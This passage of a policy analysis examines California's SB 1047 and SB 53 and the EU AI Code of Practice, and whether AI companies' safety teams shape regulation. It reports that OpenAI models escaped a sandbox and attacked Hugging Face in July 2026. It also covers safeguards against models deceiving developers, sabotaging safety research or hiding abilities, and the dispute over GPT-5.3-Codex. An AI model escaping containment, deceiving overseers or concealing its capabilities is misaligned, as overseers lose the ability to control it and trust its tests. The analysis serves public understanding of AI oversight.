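Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and the company's own proposal, and said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Amodei pointed out that some companies still had no safety framework or only a vague one, that nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its tests, and that neither the public nor lawmakers could check whether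 it kept to its plans. He still worried that officials might apply the audit rules badly or seek court orders too readily, and that employees might abuse the whistleblower protections. According to Fortune (2024), Anthropic declined to explicitly support or oppose the final bill.

### OpenAI's opposition and its former employees' reply

OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener its letter of opposition on 21 August, the same day Amodei wrote to Newsom. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but wanted the federal government to regulate them. He argued that biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security and that federal agencies had expertise the states would have to compete for. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised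 a single provision of the bill (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024).

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo answered the next day. Both had joined OpenAI to help make its systems safe and had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to do so. They wrote in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures, and had threatened to take millions of dollars in equity from departing staff unless they gave up the right to criticise the company. They argued that OpenAI had already accepted most of the bill's requirements in its voluntary commitments. The bill would have made companies show that they kept these commitments and face consequences if they didn't.

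They also rejected OpenAI's preference for federal law, because congressional leaders had said they would not pass meaningful AI regulation, and if Congress ever did, it could override California's law. Moving out of the state would not exempt a company from the bill, which applied to anyone doing business in California.

Saunders and Kokotajlo had fallen out with their former employer, so they were not neutral witnesses, but they praised Anthropic for raising specific concerns and then accepting that the amended bill was probably beneficial. They still disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested.

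### How many employees supported the bill

A larger group of employees published a statement on 9 September, when the bill was already on Newsom's desk. Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and help attackers damage critical infrastructure. They called it "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards.

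Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reports 113 signers and repeats a breakdown from the San Francisco Standard. Thirty-seven signers worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The other 76 included former employees, anonymous signers and staff of companies that did not oppose it, such as Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah. The breakdown does not separate these groups, so it shows only that at least 37 signers were current employees.

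The 37 signers took a clear professional risk, but they were a small fraction of these companies' employees. They also chose to sign, so their views may not be typical of their colleagues'. Not all of them were safety researchers; one was the head of legal at Elon Musk's company xAI. The statement is good evidence that some knowledgeable insiders considered the bill workable, but weak evidence of what most insiders thought. For comparison, Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees, including senior executives, signed a 2026 statement asking the US government to help prepare for a possible slowdown of AI.

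### Did opponents point to companies' safety work?

If safety teams had displaced this bill, its opponents might be expected to have argued that the companies were already managing the risks. OpenAI came close to this argument when Kwon cited the voluntary commitments that leading laboratories had made to the White House and wrote that federal measures "reinforced our existing practices". But he used these points to support federal regulation, and did not claim that OpenAI's safety staff made regulation unnecessary.

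Other opponents led with different objections. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Meta warned that it would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

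The bill's supporters relied much more on the companies' safety work in their arguments. Wiener did so too, along with the committee and the two former OpenAI employees. ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* quotes him describing the bill as a way to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made. Companies that had voluntarily promised to meet a requirement could not easily call it impossible.

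Anthropic's July letter is better evidence that companies' safety work displaces regulation, because Anthropic drew on its safety experience to argue for weaker state powers, and Wiener then removed some of those powers from the bill. But Anthropic also used that experience to argue that a law was necessary and helped answer the charge that the bill was unworkable, so its safety work also gave legislators a reason to pass the bill.

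### Objections from academics and open-model developers

Academics disagreed about the bill. The Markup (2024) reported that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent AI researchers, supported it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had been chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, opposed it. The law professor Lawrence Lessig joined a group of academics who admitted that the bill did not address every risk but called it a "solid step forward".

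Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download and change, had a more specific objection. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI development, called the requirements "technically infeasible" in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* and warned that they would reduce academics' and startups' access to advanced models. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute predicted that the bill would phase out open models near the frontier. The coalition argued that this could also harm safety because researchers use open models to study how AI systems work.

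SB 1047 required a developer to take reasonable care to prevent harm from modified copies of its model as well as the original. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor how people use the model and change its safeguards. This duty was harder to meet for a company that publishes its weights, because it can't stop strangers from removing the safeguards. The bill partly allowed for this by limiting the shutdown duty to models the developer still controlled, and by making anyone who spent enough on further training responsible for the result. The AI Alliance still objected when the bill reached Newsom.

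The employees' statement did little to answer this criticism. Its signers said that frontier companies could test their models and add reasonable safeguards, but most of the experience behind that claim came from companies that kept their best models private. A safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic had no special authority on the separate question of whether Meta could release an open model and still satisfy the bill.

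### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, so it could burden even basic uses of a large model. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI systems were developing and could keep pace with the technology.

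This criticism is partly fair, because the state could not extend the bill to models that cost less than $100 million to train, however dangerous they became. But Newsom's emphasis on the setting is a poor fit for frontier risks. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it is dangerous whether or not the company markets it for high-risk work.

Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He mentioned neither the employees' statement nor the companies' safety teams. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about curtailing innovation. The next year California enacted SB 53, a successor focused on disclosure.

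### Which side's influence mattered

Safety staff lent the bill technical credibility with the Assembly committee, which quoted the "Right to Warn" letter at length. Their effect on votes is less clear. The Senate approved an early version by 32 to 1 in May, before the letter came out, and the September statement came too late to affect the vote in either house. That statement may have influenced Newsom, but he still vetoed the bill.

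Company opposition may have had more influence. The encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Senate votes against the bill had grown from one to nine, even though the amendments had weakened it. Companies, trade groups and members of Congress had campaigned against it over the summer. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, quotes one of the bill's sponsors blaming the veto on the "deep pocketed tech industry".

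There is much less evidence that the companies' reputation for safety made this opposition effective. Investors and trade groups, which had no such reputation, also opposed the bill, and Newsom's remarks about innovation suggest that he cared about the industry's economic importance. Anthropic, the company best known for safety, was cautiously favourable to the bill in the end.

A single veto cannot settle whether companies' safety teams replace or support regulation. Newsom's published reasons may not include everything that influenced him, and nobody can observe what he would have done if OpenAI had stayed neutral or had employed no safety researchers. Companies' safety work might also have reassured him or some legislators, as in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, without anyone mentioning it in a letter.

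## California's SB 53

Newsom's veto message called for rules grounded in evidence about how AI systems were developing. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts, this led to a panel of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The panel's June 2025 report took "trust but verify" as its guiding idea. Companies would keep managing the risks of their own models, but they would have to disclose how, and public bodies would have some means of checking. Wiener wrote that idea into a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026.

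### From expert report to statute

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, explains that legislators who regulate AI too early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore tries to ease this dilemma by requiring AI companies, which have much of the expertise, to produce evidence that can guide later laws. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53's transparency rules in similar terms.

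Three weeks after the panel published its report, Senator Scott Wiener's press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the bill's new disclosure rules as based on the panel's recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then added more of those recommendations to the bill, including one on thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

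Company practice was the other source. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges in its opening findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but adds that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. Legislators therefore modeled the mandate on the companies' voluntary work, and imposed it because that work was uneven.

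The bill became weaker before it passed. Earlier drafts let the Attorney General change its key definitions, but under the final law the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. The final law also leaves out the annual independent audits from SB 1047, though Wiener predicts in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) that they could return under the next governor. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) blames technology industry lobbying for weakening the bill.

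Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but expected the technology to advance before one passed, and it approved of the bill's reliance on disclosure instead of prescribed technical measures. It had asked for a similar approach in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047.

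OpenAI did not support the bill until Newsom had signed it, The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It had written to Newsom in 2025 about the cost of compliance. "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," it argued (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

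### Which companies the law covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

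Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have trained models above the computing threshold. Alder had revenue of $600 million last year and Birch had $300 million. Alder counts as a large developer and must meet every requirement in the law. Birch must publish some basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, and it may not punish protected whistleblowers. It doesn't have to write a safety framework or tell the state about risks from models that only its staff use.

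The difference is even greater in enforcement, because the penalties section names only large developers. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from Alder for each violation. If Birch failed to report an incident, it would break the law, but the Attorney General could not seek this penalty. Birch's employees could still sue it for retaliation.

A company's status can change without any change in its models. If Birch belonged to a group whose other companies earned $250 million, the group's combined revenue of $550 million would make Birch a large developer. If Birch had no affiliates but its own revenue rose to $600 million next year, it would become a large developer the year after.

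Revenue indicates whether a company can afford a safety team, but it is a weak indicator of how dangerous the company's models are. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, though it conceded in its findings that their models might eventually need legislation too. SB 53 keeps SB 1047's computing threshold and places most of its duties on an even smaller group of companies, so it does not address Newsom's objection that the earlier bill covered only the largest models.

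### What the law demands and who can supply it

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

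The table lists the main duties, the internal work each one relies on, and what a company without staff to do that work would need.

| What the law demands | Which developers | In-house work that supplies it | What a company without that staff would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it each year | Large | Researchers who set danger thresholds, security engineers, managers who control releases | Consultants to draft it, then staff with the authority to apply it |
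| Publish a report with each new model | All, but only large ones must summarise risk assessments | Model testing and documentation | A contract with an outside testing organisation |
| Send the state summaries of any assessment of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Large | Monitoring of the models that employees use | Monitoring software, and analysts with access to internal systems |
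| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All | Security and incident response | An outside response firm, and good enough records for it to examine |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All, and large ones also about compliance with their frameworks | Checks of public claims against test results | Lawyers and a technical reviewer |
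| Protect whistleblowers | All, but only large ones must run an anonymous channel | Legal staff and internal investigators | An outside hotline and an independent investigator |

The framework takes the most expertise. It must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model could be dangerous, what it does if so, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. A consultant could write the framework, but someone with access to the models and influence over their release has to carry it out. A large developer without a safety team would have to build at least a small one, as food firms did under HACCP.

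In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, SB 53 penalizes both failing to plan and failing to carry out the plan. Both penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, about 0.17% of Alder's annual revenue. A company that expected to lose more than this by delaying a model would have a financial reason to break its own framework, unless it worried about bad publicity or expected to pay for several violations. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of at least $10 million for a first violation that caused harm.

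The law also gives companies some reason not to look too closely for problems. They must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, but Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which advises company lawyers, points out that the statute does not define "discover". A company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents that it has to report than one that doesn't. Similarly, a company must submit a summary of "any assessment" it makes of internal risk, so it has nothing to submit if it makes no assessments.

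The framework partly closes this gap for large developers. They must describe in it how they assess risks from internal use and identify incidents, and they must then do what they described. Birch has no framework to follow, so its duty to report depends on whatever monitoring it chooses to do.

### The employees whom the law protects

SB 53 gives no agency the right to inspect a company or test its models. The state's Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports that companies send it, and the Attorney General can sue. The staff who apply a company's published framework are the people most likely to know if the company does something different in practice.

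The law's whistleblower protection applies to a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which comes close to describing a member of an internal safety team. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for reporting a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and may not use a contract to prevent such reports. Employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the act does not mention journalists.

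If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously, update them monthly on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An executive accused in a report does not receive that report.

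Under these rules, anonymous reports from safety staff can reach directors who might otherwise hear only the chief executive's account, and their reports to the Attorney General can reach the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymized annual summary of the whistleblower reports.

The narrow definition leaves many people out. Suppose a tester at Alder finds that a model can help design a dangerous virus, and her manager ignores the result. She tells an engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety. An older California law protects employees who report violations, so either of them could report a breach of SB 53. But if Alder had broken no rule, SB 53 would protect only the tester for reporting the danger.

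SB 53's whistleblower protections do not count contractors as covered employees, though many contractors test models and SB 1047 would have protected them. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing who was eligible.

There is a case for concentrating whistleblower protections on safety staff, because they see the test results and are less likely than other employees to mistake an ordinary fault for a catastrophic risk. But the company decides whose job includes safety. A company with hardly any safety staff therefore has hardly any protected employees who could alert the state, even though these are the companies the state has the most reason to worry about.

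### Did the law only write down existing practice?

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that much of the statute "codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow". The text of the law largely supports this. A company can meet the duty to report on a new model by publishing a system card, which describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The leading developers were already releasing system cards, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* is one such card. The law also lets each company choose its own danger thresholds and safeguards.

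Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, describes the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". A company must follow its plan and be honest about it, but it can change the plan when it needs to.

Brookings says that companies *claim* to follow these practices, but they do not always do so. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that Elon Musk's xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and soon afterwards released a coding model that violated it. No law then required xAI to follow its policy. Today, the Attorney General could sue a large developer that did the same. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists holding developers to their safety commitments as one benefit of mandatory transparency.

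Some of the duties also went beyond existing practice. Companies must now tell the state about certain incidents, and large developers must summarise internal risks that they might prefer to keep to themselves. SB 53 also prohibits the misleading safety claims that Amodei had worried about in 2024, unless a company makes them reasonably and in good faith.

The law does less to stop companies from weakening their policies. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need approval, and the statute sets no standard for the justification. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from narrowing its pause pledge less than two months after the law took effect.

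The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found in its latest AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause near certain red lines. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported this in July 2026. Some of those changes may have come before the law took effect, but the law would have allowed them.

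SB 53 also requires a company to describe its approach to each topic but sets no minimum standard for that approach, so a company worried about enforcement can write vaguely. For example, it could write "we will consider a range of responses", which promises very little, instead of "we will stop training if our safeguards are not ready", which it could be penalized for breaking.

### The accusation against OpenAI

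The first public dispute over compliance came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classed it as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

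OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In its reading, the framework requires the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Its staff had tested for such autonomy and found none, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

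OpenAI also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not prove that the new one lacked the ability. It added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53. After reading the documents, he wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

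The dispute depends on what the framework meant on the day of the release and whether good faith is a defense. A court could decide the first question in the way it interprets other documents. On the second, the law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect OpenAI from a charge of misleading the public, but the law has no such exception for a company's failure to follow its own framework. If The Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI's sincere belief in a different one may not protect it.

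Nearly all the evidence on the other question, whether the model had long-range autonomy, comes from OpenAI's own staff, who chose the proxy tests, ran them and judged the results. A regulator without its own experts could not easily dispute their conclusion, any more than most meat inspectors could judge a plant's plan. Such experts are scarce, and governments have to compete with companies for them. One person who worked on Ziosi's study has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic and a third has joined OpenAI.

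The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Nolan wrote that the penalties could reach millions of dollars, but the state would have to prove several violations, since the limit is $1 million for each. Even without a penalty, the allegation was more serious than it would have been a year earlier. An outside group could compare OpenAI's published promise with its published account of the release, and OpenAI had to defend its conduct as legal as well as responsible.

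In February the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its form for incident reports, so companies had to report incidents using the contact details on its website. Wiener said that month that it was too soon to judge whether the law worked. The state's first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 2027.

### The incident that companies did not have to report

SB 53 was supposed to produce evidence for future laws, but it did not require OpenAI to report its models' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. KQED explains that the reporting requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

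The statute is a little less clear than that. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. KQED describes nothing of that kind. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law excludes such deception only in tests designed to elicit it, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion did not apply, but would still have to show both the deception and the increase in catastrophic risk. Politico also reported that the attack fell outside the law, according to The Next Web.

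OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack anyway, and in August it asked California to extend the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. A duty to monitor would reduce the advantage SB 53 gives companies that do not look for incidents.

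Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, on another possible motive. Kimura said new duties would make smaller rivals spend more on safety staff and monitoring, which could protect OpenAI like a "moat". He also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had already paid for much of this work, and said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company in that position gains if its competitors must bear the same costs, whether or not it also cares about the risk.

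The request gave legislators OpenAI's own statement that a model can be dangerous before release, which outside campaigners could not easily provide. Calvin joked about how OpenAI had treated the bill in 2025, but he welcomed the idea, which policymakers still found novel. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, was less forgiving. He wrote that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race while fighting "commonsense guardrails", and noted that some of those now asking for regulation had recently tried to overturn most state AI laws.

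Newsom ordered a review of the law in September, after further disclosures by AI companies and a public resignation from Anthropic. He gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He asked for outside evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of safety frameworks, a way to require a "kill switch", and incident reports covering a range of losses of control. California also adopted two laws on independent AI audits in September. The state published its recommendations on 18 November, and they include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

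Newsom was responding largely to evidence that companies had volunteered, since the duty to report did not cover the July attack. This supports the view that internal safety work can help bring about stricter law, because OpenAI's staff had traced the attack to their own models and the company published the finding. But Newsom was responding to news of a failure, so the case is little evidence of how legislators respond when a company's safety team appears to be succeeding, which is when one would expect the team to reassure them.

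### New York's law and a federal one

A few months after SB 53, New York enacted its own frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes the two states as the first to impose transparency and accountability on frontier model developers. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, both laws focus on making companies publish and implement safety frameworks, so New York will depend on companies' safety staff much as California does. The RAISE Act also makes developers register with the state, whereas California relies on companies to recognise that SB 53 covers them. The Next Web describes New York's requirements, and those of a similar law in Illinois, as stronger than California's.

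A federal law could replace all three. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's June 2026 proposal that Congress write the main parts of the state laws into federal law and then override state rules on the same matter, which is called federal preemption. Wiener also thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard, but he objects to preventing the states from acting while Congress does nothing. He called President Trump's December 2025 executive order, which discourages state regulation of AI, "outrageous".

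A national version of SB 53 would extend its requirements to any large developer that California cannot regulate. If it also overrode state laws, it could prevent California from adding the outside evaluators and wider incident reports that Newsom asked for in September.

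## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

A European scheme already included the outside evaluators and wider incident reports that Newsom asked for. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published a Code of Practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to comply with a binding law, the AI Act of 2024. It also covers internal safety teams in more detail than SB 53 does, with provisions on the qualifications of the people who test models, the computing power they can use and the executives who are responsible for risk.

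### What signing changes

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on the "providers" of models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable that they could do widespread harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that a model qualifies under Article 51 if it matches the abilities of the most advanced models, which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's and depends only on the model, so these duties can reach companies whose revenue is too low for most of SB 53 to apply.

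Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Article 56 provides for codes of practice that describe in detail how to meet these duties. The duties bind every such provider on the EU market, whether or not it signs a code.

Signing therefore changes how a company proves compliance but not its legal duties. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, a company that doesn't sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Signing is not a complete defence, because Article 55 reserves the legal presumption of conformity for companies that follow European harmonised standards, and the Code itself states that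 following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €300 million up to €15 million, or 5% of its turnover. By comparison, California's limit is $1 million per violation.

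### From the framework to the release

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains ten commitments. A signatory starts by writing a safety framework, which California also requires of large developers. The framework must state when during training the company will run quick tests, which levels of capability call for stronger safeguards, and when the company expects its models to reach the next level. Anthropic's 2023 policy already had versions of the first two items.

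The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. At least once a year it must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it. It can change the framework without permission, provided it records how and why.

Next, the company must search for risks its model could pose, including four that every signatory must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. For each risk, the company describes how the harm might happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a percentage range or just a word such as "moderate", so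 the critic's 2023 objection to Anthropic's use of "unlikely" could also apply to the Code.

Signatories then decide whether the risk is acceptable, and they commit to develop, release or use a model only if it is. This is close to the pause pledge that Anthropic, a signatory, dropped from its own policy seven months after the Code came out. The Code sets no figure for acceptable risk. Each company writes its own criteria and applies them to its own model. The criteria must leave a safety margin and, in most cases, be measurable. The Code does not expressly settle whether a company may call a risk acceptable because competitors' models pose it anyway.

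If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get round them. Security must protect at least against company insiders and against a team of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. As written, the provision on insiders requires more than Anthropic's level 3 standard, which had excluded sophisticated insiders since May 2025.

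By the time it releases the model, the company must normally send the AI Office a model report. The report must justify the release, describe the conditions under which that justification would fail, and include all the relevant test results. It must also contain at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where nearly all the evidence came from OpenAI's own staff, such samples would let a regulator check the company's conclusion against some of the raw evidence. The company updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. The company does not need the AI Office's approval before release.

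### Who tests the model

The Code covers internal testers in more detail than any other law or policy discussed so far. Testing teams must have both technical skill and knowledge of the particular risk. As evidence of this expertise, the Code suggests a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, authorship of a widely used test, or three years of work in the field.

The company must also give the team the resources to do its job, including information about the training data, enough computing power to repeat tests, engineers to fix faults that make a model look less capable than it is, and access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. The Code describes 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests, so a company that allowed much less time would have to justify it.

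Independent outsiders must also test the model, with the same kinds of access and resources as internal testers. They must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, though the company chooses them. Because the Code requires external tests in addition to internal ones, a company cannot comply by outsourcing all its testing. If it has no testing team, it must build one, as food firms had to under HACCP.

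A company can skip the external tests in two situations. One is when the new model is about as safe as an existing one, or safer. Suppose a company released a model in June 2025 that scored 60 on the relevant benchmarks. If its new, cheaper model scores 58 and the company foresees no new way for it to cause harm, the exemption can apply, even though the older model never went through the Code's process. A new model that scores 75 would need external tests. The exemption therefore rarely helps companies at the frontier, whose newest models are usually their most capable.

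The other situation is more open to abuse. A company may go ahead without external evaluators if it looked for qualified ones early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then treat the missing tests as an added uncertainty when it assesses the risk, and explain in the model report why it had no evaluator. Few organisations can do this work, so some companies will search in good faith and find no one, and the AI Office has to distinguish these cases from searches designed to fail.

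After release, a company must give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. It may not retaliate against them if they follow basic rules, and normally may not delay their publications by more than 30 business days. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the Code's requirements for outside testing with the practices of eight companies, including three Chinese developers that have not signed the Code.

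### Responsibility and risk culture

Under the Code, a company must say who is responsible for risk at every level. It can meet this requirement by following a suggested structure. A board committee oversees risk management, and the executives who run research and products manage the risks their work creates. A separate executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitors how they manage those risks. Someone else, such as a head of internal audit, tells the board whether the arrangements work. Smaller companies can use a simpler version.

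The Code addresses the problem that safety staff work for people who want to release the model. Managers can still overrule the safety staff, but the monitoring executive isn't responsible for the product's success, and the board hears from someone other than the chief executive. The board must also check whether safety staff have enough people, money, information and computing power.

The provisions on risk culture are looser. Signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture", and the Code lists possible signs of one, such as staff saying in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, or the company not punishing people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. These are examples, so a company can miss one without clearly breaking the Code. OpenAI has signed the Code, but the AI Office would have trouble using this list to judge whether the company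 was right to dismiss three safety researchers in 2026. The EU's whistleblower directive, which the Code leaves intact, gives employees firmer protection.

### Reporting incidents

A signatory must report an incident to the AI Office within two days of learning that its model was involved in seriously disrupting critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These deadlines also apply if the company reasonably suspects that its model was the cause.

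The duty covers a model's whole life, including its development. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report, therefore looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. A lawyer could dispute this, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident overrides the Code's wording. The Commission also could not fine anyone until August. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) reported a complaint from a European association of small technology companies that Europe's response to the attack "has been silence".

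### Did company practice make the Code possible?

The Code's framework resembles the policies that AI companies had already written, with levels of capability, tests to detect them and safeguards tied to each level. This resemblance supports the view that safety teams make mandates workable, but some companies were writing their policies while the Code was being drafted. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, more than half of them that year.

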